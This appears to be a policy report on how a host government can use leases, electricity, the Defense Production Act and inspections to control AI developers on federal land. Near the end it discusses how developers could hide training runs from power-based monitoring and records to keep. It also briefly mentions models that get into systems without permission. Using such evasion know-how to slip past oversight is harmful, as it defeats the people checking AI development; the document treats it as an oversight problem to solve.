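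A computing cluster is harder for a government to put to use than an airliner, though. An airliner can carry soldiers on the day it arrives, but government staff would have to load their own software and data onto a cluster's chips before using it, and classified work needs approved rooms. A host government that expects to use its claim in a crisis should rehearse doing so every year.

### What a developer loses when the state takes a quarter of its chips

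Suppose a developer's training run is using a whole cluster and has 60 days left when the state takes a quarter of the chips for 30 days. The state gets 7.5 cluster-days of work, where a cluster-day is the whole cluster running for one day.

Some training runs can continue on fewer chips. The developer saves a checkpoint, spreads the model across the remaining chips and trains at about three-quarters of the original speed. Over 30 days, the run completes 22.5 days of work, so it finishes about 7.5 days late.

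Other runs can't continue on fewer chips. Developers often split a model across chips, and their software may work only with a particular number of them. The remaining chips may also have too little memory for the whole model. In either case, the run stops and finishes 30 days late, although the state has used only 7.5 cluster-days.

The equipment at Paducah could lose about $38 million in value a day. At that rate, 7.5 cluster-days are worth $288 million and 30 are worth $1.15 billion. If the state pays only for the chips it uses, a developer whose training run can't continue on fewer chips is left about $860 million worse off. The loss is smaller if the developer can use the idle chips for other work, such as smaller experiments. Even so, an official could use a loosely worded emergency clause to impose a large loss on the developer at a much smaller cost to the state, which would also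 get useful work for its money.

Much of this loss is avoidable. If the state took the whole cluster for 7.5 days instead, it would get the same amount of computing, and both kinds of run would finish 7.5 days late. A preemption clause should therefore let the developer choose how to deliver the computing time, or provide equivalent chips at another site, unless the emergency requires particular machines or steady capacity for the whole month. The clause should also cap the number of days per year and set a payment for a stopped run.

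### Control through electricity

The military's claims on electricity are becoming stronger. The U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Army asked for power plants at seven eastern bases that would sell to the grid in normal times and supply the base during an outage. Holland & Knight report that those plants had to take over if an outage lasted more than four hours. For the nine bases it offered in November, the Army cut this to one hour, and it prefers plants that can supply the base for up to 90 days. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run independently for at least three months, so the 90-day preference may eventually become a requirement.

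Whether this affects training depends mostly on fuel. Suppose a base needs 50 megawatts and the plant beside it produces 1,000. While gas keeps flowing, the base takes only 5% of the output. But suppose the gas supply fails and the plant has stored only enough fuel to run the base for 14 days. Running at full output would burn that fuel in about 17 hours, so the operator would have to shut down the data center almost immediately to save it for the base. Holland & Knight note that the plants must be able to disconnect users automatically when power is short, and the data center would probably be the largest user.

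#### Texas's 2025 law

Texas can cut off large users of electricity whether or not they rent public land. Under Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, customers with demand of at least 75 megawatts that connect to the state's main grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid operator, ERCOT, orders blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can also have them switch to backup generators or use less power, after reasonable notice. A separate program will pay large customers that volunteer to cut their demand before an emergency.

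The law probably matters for a data center at Fort Hood, which is in ERCOT's territory. It wouldn't apply in the same way at Fort Bliss, because El Paso is on the western grid. Some of the nine new bases are also under exclusive federal jurisdiction, which may limit what state regulators can do there, according to the National Law Review.

The law is triggered by an electricity shortage, so it would be a poor way to pressure one developer over a risky model. The blackouts may also be too short to delay training much. During the February 2021 winter storm, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, kept some customers off for about 70 hours. An outage of that length would delay a training run by roughly three days, plus the time needed to restart.

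A cluster may not have to stop if the grid needs only a partial cut in power use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI reduced the power use of 256 chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing lower-priority work. A single training run that fills the cluster would leave less lower-priority work to pause, but the developer could still slow the chips.

#### Federal emergency orders

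During a war or an electricity emergency, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and utilities to connect and deliver electricity. In May 2025 the secretary ordered the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open days before it was due to close, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. During a winter storm in January 2026, he let ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, call on backup generators at data centers.

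At Paducah, the secretary could use the section to issue an emergency order requiring NextEra's gas plants to supply the region, which might leave the campus short of electricity and hurt the Department of Energy's own tenant. The section covers generating and delivering electricity but doesn't mention using it, so it is doubtful that the secretary could order a data center to consume less. Sending the electricity elsewhere would have much the same effect.

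The statute leaves the affected companies to agree on payment, and federal regulators can set the terms if they can't. After the Campbell order, regulators let the plant's owner recover its costs from customers across much of the Midwest. A developer that lost power would probably have to seek compensation under its own electricity contract or lease. Where the state supplies the power, as the Tennessee Valley Authority does indirectly for xAI, the supply contract can also allow interruptions.

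### What a government could do with the computing time

A priority claim gives a government computing capacity for a crisis without the cost of owning idle machines. At Paducah's prices, a quarter of the equipment would lose about $3.5 billion in value each year, and 30 days of government use would account for $288 million of that loss. Even if the government compensated the developer for a stopped run, it would pay about a third of the cost of owning the machines for the year. It could use the time to defend computer networks during a cyberattack, for example, or to test a model it suspected was dangerous.

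Safety research would benefit more from a fixed share, because researchers need to plan experiments months ahead. Developers' voluntary promises of computing time have been unreliable. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on controlling highly capable AI. OpenAI disbanded the team the following year, and former employees told Fortune that it had never received close to that amount. The host could enforce a similar promise if it were included in a lease.

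Even a small share of a large campus would be useful. One percent of the equipment at Paducah would be worth $700 million, more than twice the £225 million that Britain spent on Isambard-AI, its largest public supercomputer for AI research. But to study the developer's newest model, outside researchers would also need permission to use it, which the developer might be much less willing to give than computing time.

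### Hidden rent and dependence

If the U.S. government takes computing time as rent, it gets the service without asking Congress for money to buy it. The military leasing statute allows payment in utilities and in other services related to activities on the land, so computing time probably qualifies. Legislators who might have objected to a $100 million purchase could easily miss a lease that provided the same service.

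The base also gives up whatever the rent would have bought. The U.S. Air Force page for Edwards mentions gyms and chapels as possible uses of payments in kind. In DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, the economist Jason Walter called payment in kind concerning. He warned that a data center on federal land could be exempt from local taxes while needing more infrastructure, and that payment in kind might make this worse.

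Land rent would pay for little computing time. In the earlier example, Paducah's 785 acres would rent for $39 million a year, while the equipment there would lose $14 billion in value annually. The rent would therefore cover less than 0.3% of the machines' time, and even less after counting buildings, electricity and staff. A developer that agrees to give the host 5% of its computing time is either paying extra for fast permits and power or expects to recover the cost another way, such as through lower cash rent or a government contract.

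A claim on a fixed number of chips will also lose value over the lease. The hourly price of renting Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, fell from around $8 in 2023 to under $3 at many cloud companies in 2025. A claim on 1,000 of those chips for 50 years would be nearly worthless long before the lease ended. The host should ask for a percentage of whatever chips are on the site, with a rule that its share can't come from the oldest ones.

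The Army's wish to do secret work also conflicts with its wish for surge capacity. For the nine new bases, its first preference is isolated data centers built for Top Secret work, according to Holland & Knight. In a crisis, the Army couldn't move that work into the commercial halls next door, which wouldn't be cleared for it. It would have to pay for extra secure space in advance or limit the surge to unclassified work.

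The more a host uses its claim, the more it depends on the tenant and the harder it is to threaten eviction. The site could also be unavailable in the crisis for which the Army reserved it. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*, which cites the Guardian. A host that wants to keep its power to evict should use its share for work it can move or postpone, and keep a second source of computing and electricity for the rest.

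## What the Defense Production Act adds to a host's powers

A statute might give a government powers over a developer that its lease does not. The main American candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the president could steer private industry toward defense production. It applies to developers on private land as well as to tenants on federal land. But Congress designed it for obtaining supplies, so it is more useful for getting something from a developer than for stopping the developer's work.

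### In force until December 11, 2026

Most of the act is in force until December 11, 2026. A spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it from September 30. The president signed that law on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

Congress may well extend the act again. It did so in December 2025 through the annual defense authorization bill, but the future of this year's bill is uncertain because Democrats take over both chambers in January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Congress could also extend expiring programs briefly, into early 2027, which Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists among the most likely outcomes. Anyone relying on the act after December 11 will need to check what Congress did.

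Four provisions of the act have no expiry date, so a lapse would not remove them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). One protects companies from damages when they obey an order under the act. Another lets competing companies make voluntary agreements for national defense and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. AI developers could in principle use such an agreement to pause training together, if officials found that a pause served national defense.

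When the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, but they can arguably keep placing orders under standing contracts that already had a priority rating, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A host that expects to need computing time in a crisis should therefore sign a rated standing contract beforehand. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in October and November 2025.

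A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend most of the act to September 2031 and let the president use its priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit might not constrain a president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

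### Title I: orders a company has to accept

Under Title I, officials can attach a priority rating to a purchase. The supplier has to accept the rated order, deliver it before unrated orders and charge no more than it charges comparable customers. An executive who willfully refuses can face up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

The government can place a rated order with a supplier it has no existing contract with. At Paducah, where an AI developer would rent from Brookfield, officials could place a rated order with the developer. They could also place one with Brookfield, which would then have to place rated orders with any suppliers it needed to fill the government's order.

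Title I doesn't apply to contracts of employment, so the president can order a company to deliver a service but can't order an engineer to keep working for it. A government that took over a data center could not use the act to conscript the people who know how to continue the training run.

#### When a company can refuse

Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, its regulations let a supplier refuse a rated order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't offer the item or service ordered. The supplier can also refuse if it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years.

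A cloud company that rents out chips would have trouble using any of these grounds for refusing an order. Suppose the Army uses the Defense Production Act to order the use of 10,000 chips for 30 days at the company's normal price. The company has to make room, if necessary by interrupting a customer's training run. The customer probably can't collect damages from the cloud company for the delay.

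A developer that uses all its chips itself has a better case, because it can argue that it has sold only access to its models, never computing time. The Army could reply that answering customers' questions takes chips, so the developer routinely sells computing time. If the developer had instead rented out 2% of its cluster over the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders up to about that amount, but it could refuse an order for the whole cluster.

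A host can settle this argument in advance by using the lease to require the tenant, and any developer that rents from it, to accept rated orders for computing time even if they have never sold any. That would make the act more useful at the host's site than at a private one.

#### Allocation

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, officials can require a company to reserve capacity for rated orders, cap how much of a resource it uses for a given purpose, or issue a directive. A directive can order a company to stop or reduce production, or to use a facility for another purpose.

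The regulations may prevent the government from using an allocation directive to halt a training run. They restrict allocation to shortages that rated orders can't solve or would make worse, and they require officials to spread the burden fairly among suppliers. The president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

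A president could find that AI chips were scarce and allocate them away from very large training runs. This would be easier to defend if it applied to every developer rather than just one. An order to stop a single run because the model looked dangerous would not address scarcity, and the developer could challenge it on that ground.

A court would have few precedents to guide it. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, whose work Rozenshtein (2026) discusses in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

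#### Buying chips and helping tenants

A rated order for new chips is the simplest use of the act in AI, because Nvidia already sells them. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argued that a president could use the act to obtain chips and start a public cloud without waiting for Congress to fund one in the usual way. A host government may already have the land and power, which would give it an advantage. It would still have to pay for the chips, and its order would push back deliveries to private developers.

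The act would not let a host simply order its tenant to hand over the chips already in the building. Developers don't normally sell their chips, so the tenant could refuse on the ground that it doesn't supply that item.

Priority ratings can also help a tenant. The Department of Energy, the host at Paducah and Portsmouth, has its own rating program for energy, which covers both emergencies and ordinary times (Department of Energy, *Priorities and Allocation Program*, 2026). If the department could justify it, a rating might move a tenant's order for turbines or transformers up a manufacturer's waiting list. A developer in a hurry might accept safety conditions in return.

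### Title III: loans and purchases

Title III lets the government expand production through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. For purchases and subsidies, the U.S. Code requires the president to find in writing that the item is essential to national defense, that industry can't reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the chosen method is the most cost-effective and practical. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortfall also need an act of Congress.

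Presidents can waive some of these requirements. An October 2026 determination on petroleum did so to speed up refining projects, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026). Data centers may already qualify for support. An April determination on large-scale energy infrastructure included them, according to Sheridan Express' *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026), a post on a local news blog.

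Title III also lets the government install its own equipment in privately owned facilities. The government could therefore gain the leverage of owning the chips without owning the land or the building.

Cost is the main obstacle. The fund that pays for Title III can carry over at most $750 million in uncommitted money each year, about 1% of the cost of Paducah's equipment. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for the act in fiscal year 2027, but that request covers munitions, minerals and chemicals. Even the full amount would buy less than half of the equipment.

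A loan could give the government influence for less money, because the borrower has to accept the government's terms. Under H.R. 7688, the government would take a first claim on a loan's collateral when the fund's manager required it. If the collateral were the chips, the government could take the most valuable part of the site after a default. As with a loan guarantee, though, lending to the tenant would make evicting the tenant more expensive for the government.

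### Title VII: demanding information

Title VII lets the government demand reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when necessary to administer the act. In October 2023, President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 to require developers to report on the training of their most powerful models, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harmful things.

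The order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data came mainly from biological sequences. It also required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the number format.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to compel these reports. The department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

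Supporters could argue that the government can't plan for defense without knowing which companies can build the most capable models. Rozenshtein recalls that Republican critics called the requirement overreach. On the narrower reading of Title VII, Congress wanted officials to study whether industry could meet defense needs, not to supervise software safety. The revocation ended the program before a court settled the matter.

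Title VII is useful to a host because it also applies to a developer's other sites. Under a lease at Paducah, the host could learn only what happens there, whereas the 2023 order covered training runs wherever they took place.

### Demanding a model

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use of its Claude models. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued that the government's legal authority depended on whether it was demanding an existing product on different terms or a new product.

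A developer may sell a model under a contract that bans certain uses, and the government may want it without the ban. The government can argue that it is asking for the same weights and capabilities under a different contract. It can also point to the allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary.

The developer can answer that its usage rules are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. It can also rely on its right to refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms, though the Commerce Department could override that refusal. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

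The government might instead demand that a developer retrain a model to remove its safety behavior. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the developer could refuse the order on the grounds that it doesn't supply that product. Federal emergency officials have taken the broader view that companies can be made to accept orders for things they don't normally make. Baker objects that Congress would have stated such a power plainly if it had meant to grant it.

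The government can argue from the act's definitions, which count developing a critical technology as a service. In response, the developer could invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that an agency has vast powers the statute doesn't clearly grant. It could also argue under the First Amendment that training choices are a form of expression, a question courts have not settled.

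Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests, finding that the government was asking for authority Congress had chosen not to grant. The government would have a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly allows compulsion, than the FBI had under a general statute about court orders.

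#### Safety demands and weights

The distinction between existing and new products also matters for a host's safety demands. If a host wants a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, the developer can argue that it runs such tests only for itself and has never sold them. If the host wants the developer to delay a release, it isn't ordering a product. The act therefore gives the government a better case for obtaining a model than for delaying a release.

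A demand for a copy of the weights falls in between. Most leading developers sell access to their models and keep the weights, so a copy of the weights would be something they don't supply. But OpenAI has already deployed models on Venado, the government supercomputer at Los Alamos, so officials could argue that installing a model on a second government machine is a service it already provides. That argument would probably cover a working copy under similar restrictions, but it would be a much weaker basis for demanding the right to modify the model or give it to a rival.

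### What remains of the power to seize

The original act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed the title granting that power to expire in 1953. Older statutes still let the government seize factories, but they suit steel and ammunition much better than AI.

#### Section 3816

Section 3816 of Title 50, which dates from the Selective Service Act of 1948, lets the president order from a company articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy use, according to the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* (2019). If the company refuses, the president can take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and operate it to produce what he ordered. The government has to pay fair and just compensation.

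The procedure, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry*, is slow. The president must first consult the National Security Resources Board, which was abolished in 1953. For an order above $25 million, he must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days, not counting longer congressional recesses. At $3 per chip-hour, an order for 10,000 chips would pass $25 million in 35 days, so an order for a large share of a frontier cluster would almost certainly trigger the wait.

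It is also doubtful that computing time or a trained model is an "article" or "material". In *ClearCorrect Operating v. International Trade Commission* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that "articles" in a tariff law meant physical things and did not include digital data. A court might read the 1948 statute the same way. Congress wrote a special clause for steel producers, with up to three years in prison for refusing, but none for computing.

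The government could perhaps use section 3816 against a chipmaker that refused an order for military chips. It would have great difficulty using the section to seize a data center over a dangerous model being trained there, because the government would be trying to prevent production.

#### Wartime statutes

Another statute, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, applies "in time of war or when war is imminent". It lets the president order products that a company usually makes or is capable of making, and seize the plants of companies that refuse. A company therefore couldn't object that it doesn't normally sell the item, though the text still refers to products and materials. The statute doesn't define war, so lawyers could dispute whether a conflict that Congress hasn't declared, such as the one with Iran in 2026, counts.

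The Communications Act comes closer than the Defense Production Act to giving the government the power to halt a training run. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he can close facilities for wire communication or let a federal department use them, with compensation. A data center's fiber links probably qualify, but it is much less clear that its servers do. Cutting the links alone would not stop a training run inside one building.

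### Youngstown: no seizure without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, and the companies sued.

The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Black's opinion held that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither. Congress had passed seizure statutes, including the one that is now section 3816, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. Congress had also considered a broader seizure power for labor disputes in 1947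 and rejected it.

Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. A president who seized a data center without a statute would at best be in the uncertain category. The developer would argue that the seizure belongs in the weakest category, because Congress let the requisition title expire and left a slower procedure in place.

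*Youngstown* doesn't prevent a seizure that Congress has authorized, and even an unauthorized seizure can last for weeks before a court ends it. Truman's government held the mills for about eight weeks before the Court ruled, and a delay that long would matter to a developer racing to release a model.

*Youngstown* does not stop the government from ending a lease when the lease allows it, because the government is then using its own property under a leasing statute. But the lease, building and machines are the tenant's property. If the president sent officials into the server halls without authority from the lease or a statute, the order would probably be unlawful even though the land is federal.

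### What hosting adds

The table compares the act, including its information power, with hosting. It leaves out the wartime statutes.

| What the state wants | The act alone | Hosting alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Usually enough against a company that rents out chips; doubtful against a developer that uses all its own | Enough if the lease has a priority claim or the state owns the chips | The lease can remove the tenant's grounds for refusing a rated order |
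| A halt to training | Doubtful, because a halt supplies nothing | Enough at that site if the lease has a step-in right; ending the lease is slower | Little more than hosting alone |
| Access to a finished model | Probably enough on the developer's normal terms; contested on other terms | Not enough unless the developer has promised it | The lease can settle the disputed terms in advance |
| Information | Probably enough, wherever the developer trains | Only what the lease allows, and only about that site | The host can check the developer's reports against its own measurements |
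| The weights | Doubtful, but stronger if the developer has supplied copies before | Not enough, even if they are stored on the state's machines | The lease can require a deposited copy; the act adds little |

A skeptic could argue that hosting adds little to the powers the act already gives the government. The act covers every developer, including those that would never rent federal land, and officials can use it without negotiating anything years in advance. Disobeying it is a crime. The threat alone may be enough. Baker notes that companies sometimes give way in consultation because the authority exists. In an emergency, Congress could also pass a new law quickly, as the British Parliament did in one day for British Steel.

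This argument is convincing for computing time from cloud companies and for information, since the government can get most of what it wants without owning any land. It is weaker when the government wants a developer to refrain from something, because the act does not clearly grant that power and a lease can.

Hosting also puts the government in a better position in court. Rozenshtein expects a developer that received an order under the act to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. A tenant that loses its site under a lease usually has to move out and sue for money. A lease also stays in force if Congress lets the act lapse.

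If a developer with several sites resumes a halted run at a private data center, nothing in the Defense Production Act clearly lets the government stop it again.

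## What a host government can inspect

To enforce a safety condition in a lease, a government has to find out whether the developer broke it. Federal leases usually let officials onto the site, and Perkins Coie notes that private landlords typically have more limited inspection rights. But agencies wrote the federal inspection clauses to protect land, water and workers, so an inspector can learn a lot about the size of a computing cluster and almost nothing about the model being trained on it.

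### What entry clauses are for

Government landlords usually inspect leased sites for environmental and safety reasons. At the Riverbank Army Ammunition Plant, a polluted industrial site in California, the *Environmental Protection Provisions* of an Army lease let the Army inspect for compliance with environmental, safety and occupational health law. The Army normally gives 24 hours' notice but can enter without it for safety, environmental, operational or security reasons, and the tenant can't claim compensation for the entry. A second clause lets officials drill, take samples and install wells, which the Army needs to do because chromium and cyanide have contaminated the groundwater.

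A data center tenant on the same terms would have to show inspectors its diesel tanks, cooling chemicals and fire exits, but not its training records.

At Oak Ridge, the U.S. Department of Energy wanted a broader right to enter the site for any purpose "not inconsistent with" the tenant's permitted use. Its officials could enter at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, when the tenant's fence could not keep them out. Since the wording doesn't mention the environment or safety, an official could argue that it covers a visit to check on a training run. The department's request also bans any use that harms the health and safety of the community, which might give an official worried about a dangerous model another reason to enter.

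The tenant would answer that these provisions concern physical hazards, and that a right to enter a room doesn't include a right to log in to its machines. The second argument is hard to rebut. A bidder should also check whether the draft ground lease has a narrower entry clause than the main text.

The department came closest to a right to information in the foreign-influence clauses it might require. The tenant would have to give notice before an entity from a country of concern got physical or remote access to the project's equipment, and report plans to install internet-connected equipment from such a country. These notices would not show officials how anyone with access used the equipment.

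### What a host can see without the tenant's help

At Oak Ridge, the tenant would submit drawings and specifications for its utility connections before the department granted easements to the electricity, gas, water and communications companies. Officials would therefore know, before construction started, how much power the building could draw and roughly how much data its fiber could carry.

Once the site is running, electricity use is the most informative measurement, but the host may not have the readings. At Oak Ridge, the meter would normally belong to the local utility. A host that also supplies the power already has the readings. Any other host should have the tenant authorize the utility to share them. If the tenant runs its own gas turbines, the host also needs the fuel records.

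Inspectors can check a data hall's reported electricity use against the heat its cooling system removes, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. If the reported use is 20 megawatts but the cooling system removes 80 megawatts of heat, the hall has a faulty meter or a hidden power source.

Inspectors can learn how much equipment has arrived by tracking deliveries and walking through the data hall. Nvidia's GB200 design puts 72 chips in a rack that draws about 120 kilowatts. Inspectors could count several hundred racks in a day, though they couldn't tell by looking whether the machines were in use.

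How much the host knows about who enters depends on the site. Guards at an Army base control the gates and can keep a record of visitors. The Oak Ridge parcel nearest the laboratory lies outside the laboratory's fence and has no access restrictions of its own, so the department would have no such record unless the lease required one.

None of these observations shows a run's training data, code, weights, safety test results or purpose. The same racks, drawing the same power, could be training a model to read X-rays or to find security flaws in banking software.

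### Estimating a training run from its electricity

A host can still use electricity to work out how large a training run could have been:

Chips = facility power ÷ all-in power per chip

Operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

All-in power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by servers, networking and cooling. Utilization is the share of the chip's rated speed that the run achieves. It is often 30% to 50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

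Suppose a developer fills a 100-megawatt site, the smallest the Air Force would accept on its bases, with GB200 racks and trains one model for 90 days. Each chip accounts for about 1.7 kilowatts of the rack's power, or roughly 2 kilowatts including cooling and the rest of the building. The site can therefore run about 50,000 chips, or nearly 700 racks.

Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the whole cluster can perform 1.25 × 10²⁰. At 40% utilization, the 90-day run would use about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, almost four times the threshold at which the 2023 executive order required a report. It would pass that threshold after 23 days.

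The result depends heavily on utilization and number format, neither of which the host can see from the meter. Number format matters because the chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers now use for much of their training.

| Utilization | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 5.8 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
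| 100% (ceiling) | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

The ceiling is the most reliable figure, since no run can exceed the hardware's rated speed. If a hall of GB200 racks averaged less than 5 megawatts over the 90 days, it couldn't have completed 10²⁶ operations even at full 8-bit speed. A host can therefore use electricity data to rule out a large run much more confidently than to prove that one took place. The host needs to know which chips are in the racks, because a newer chip that does twice as much work per watt would double every figure in the table.

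#### What spoils the estimate

The calculation assumes that every chip is training one model. If half of them are doing inference, which means answering users' questions, the training run is half as large. The pattern of power use can help separate the two. Demand for inference tends to rise and fall with the working day, while a large training run makes thousands of chips pause and restart together. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while it trained Llama 3. But these swings can damage equipment, so developers smooth them out with batteries or dummy calculations, which also removes this sign of training.

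Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from serving customers. The model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from their scores, so most of the chips may be generating answers, much as they would for customers.

Idle machines also use power. If an idle chip drew half a kilowatt and a busy one drew two, each including its share of the building's power, 10,000 idle chips would use as much power as 2,500 busy ones.

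On a shared campus, a power meter at the boundary might not reveal one tenant's training run. A 100-megawatt run, for example, would be about 8% of Paducah's planned computing load. The host would need a separate meter for each hall, and even then a developer that rents part of a hall could be hard to isolate.

A developer can divide a run between sites or start from a partly trained model brought from elsewhere, so a host that measured 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations might have seen the whole run or only its final tenth.

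### The operator knows more than the landlord

Companies that rent out computing time have better information than landlords. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies could help governments oversee AI by securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. They already have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. The researchers think providers could probably use this data to develop ways to tell whether a customer was training a frontier model and how much computing it used.

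Without access to a customer's code and data, even a provider can't check what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. The chips would run the work in a protected mode and issue a signed statement of which program ran. Heim and colleagues also list evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer could disguise training as something else.

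For a host government, the choice of whom to ask for information may matter more than the right to enter the site. If a cloud company runs the machines at Paducah, its records would show which customer used which chips, which an inspector couldn't learn by touring the building. If the developer runs its own machines, the host has to rely on the developer's records and needs some way to check them.

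### Terms a host would need to check safety

A government that buys services usually gets some of these rights as part of the purchase. Perkins Coie lists incident reporting and audit rights among typical requirements of federal contracts. A host that is only a landlord, as the Air Force may be, would have to write them into the lease.

A host government could require developers to give 30 days' notice before starting any training run they expect to exceed 10²⁶ operations, including the run's dates, number of chips and purpose. The operation count should include the computing used to train any earlier model that the run builds on. Otherwise, developers could stay below the threshold by training in stages.

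**Logs.** The developer would keep records of which jobs ran on which chips. Every night it could send the host a digital fingerprint of that day's log, a short code that would change if anyone edited the log. The host could not read the log from the code, but if it later had reason to inspect the log, it could check that the two still matched. The developer could still record false information, so the host should also compare the logs with the power readings for each hall.

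To judge whether a model is dangerous, outside experts have to use it. They need a version without the filters that block harmful answers, enough computing time, and several weeks with it before release. Ideally, they can also train the model further, since someone who stole the weights could do the same. If they work on machines inside the data center, the weights don't have to leave it. A short-lived executive order of January 2025 would have tied evaluation duties to federal sites.

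The lease should list the incidents that the developer must report, such as stolen weights or a model that gets into systems it had no permission to use, and set a reporting deadline in hours. The duty to report should cover any model trained on the site, even after the model leaves the site, because the incident may happen in another state.

The Army already uses a similar approach for pollution at Riverbank, where the tenant must submit an environmental compliance plan and get the Army's written approval before moving in. The tenant must also keep a plan for responding to chemical spills and include the environmental provisions in every sublease. A host could ask for a model safety plan in the same way, but it would need better-qualified staff to review it, since an official who can judge a spill plan probably can't judge a plan for containing a model that behaves unexpectedly.

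Perkins Coie warns that developers who give the government incomplete or inaccurate information can face liability under the False Claims Act, a federal fraud statute, or a ban from government contracts. A ban would worry a developer that sells models to the Pentagon. But the government can impose these penalties only if someone discovers that the report was false.

### Trade secrets and spies

Developers keep secret much of what a safety inspector would want to see. Logs may show how long a run took, how often it failed and how the developer divided the work among chips, all of which would interest a competitor.

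American law gives developers some protection against disclosure of their trade secrets. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets without authorization can go to prison, and agencies can withhold confidential business information from people who request government records. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. If the government discloses data that a company submitted under a promise of confidentiality, it may owe compensation. A lease should therefore state which records are confidential and which agencies can see them.

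Theft is a bigger worry than official disclosure. Each inspector is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or impersonate, and each archive of logs is another target for hackers. If the host collected model weights, those would be the worst target. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people, even though it had strong reasons to protect them.

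Inspectors can do most safety checks without taking copies. They could read logs on a machine inside the building, without phones or storage devices, and leave with only their findings. Evaluators can query a model without being able to download it. Developers will still resist when the host is a foreign state with its own AI companies, as it would be at Stargate UAE. American export rules may also limit what developers can show that state's inspectors.

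### Constitutional limits on searches

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a plumbing and electrical company turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the company, although it made inspection warrants easier to get than criminal warrants. Industries with a long history of close regulation are an exception, but the Court in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) counted only four: liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. A court would probably not add AI without a detailed statute.

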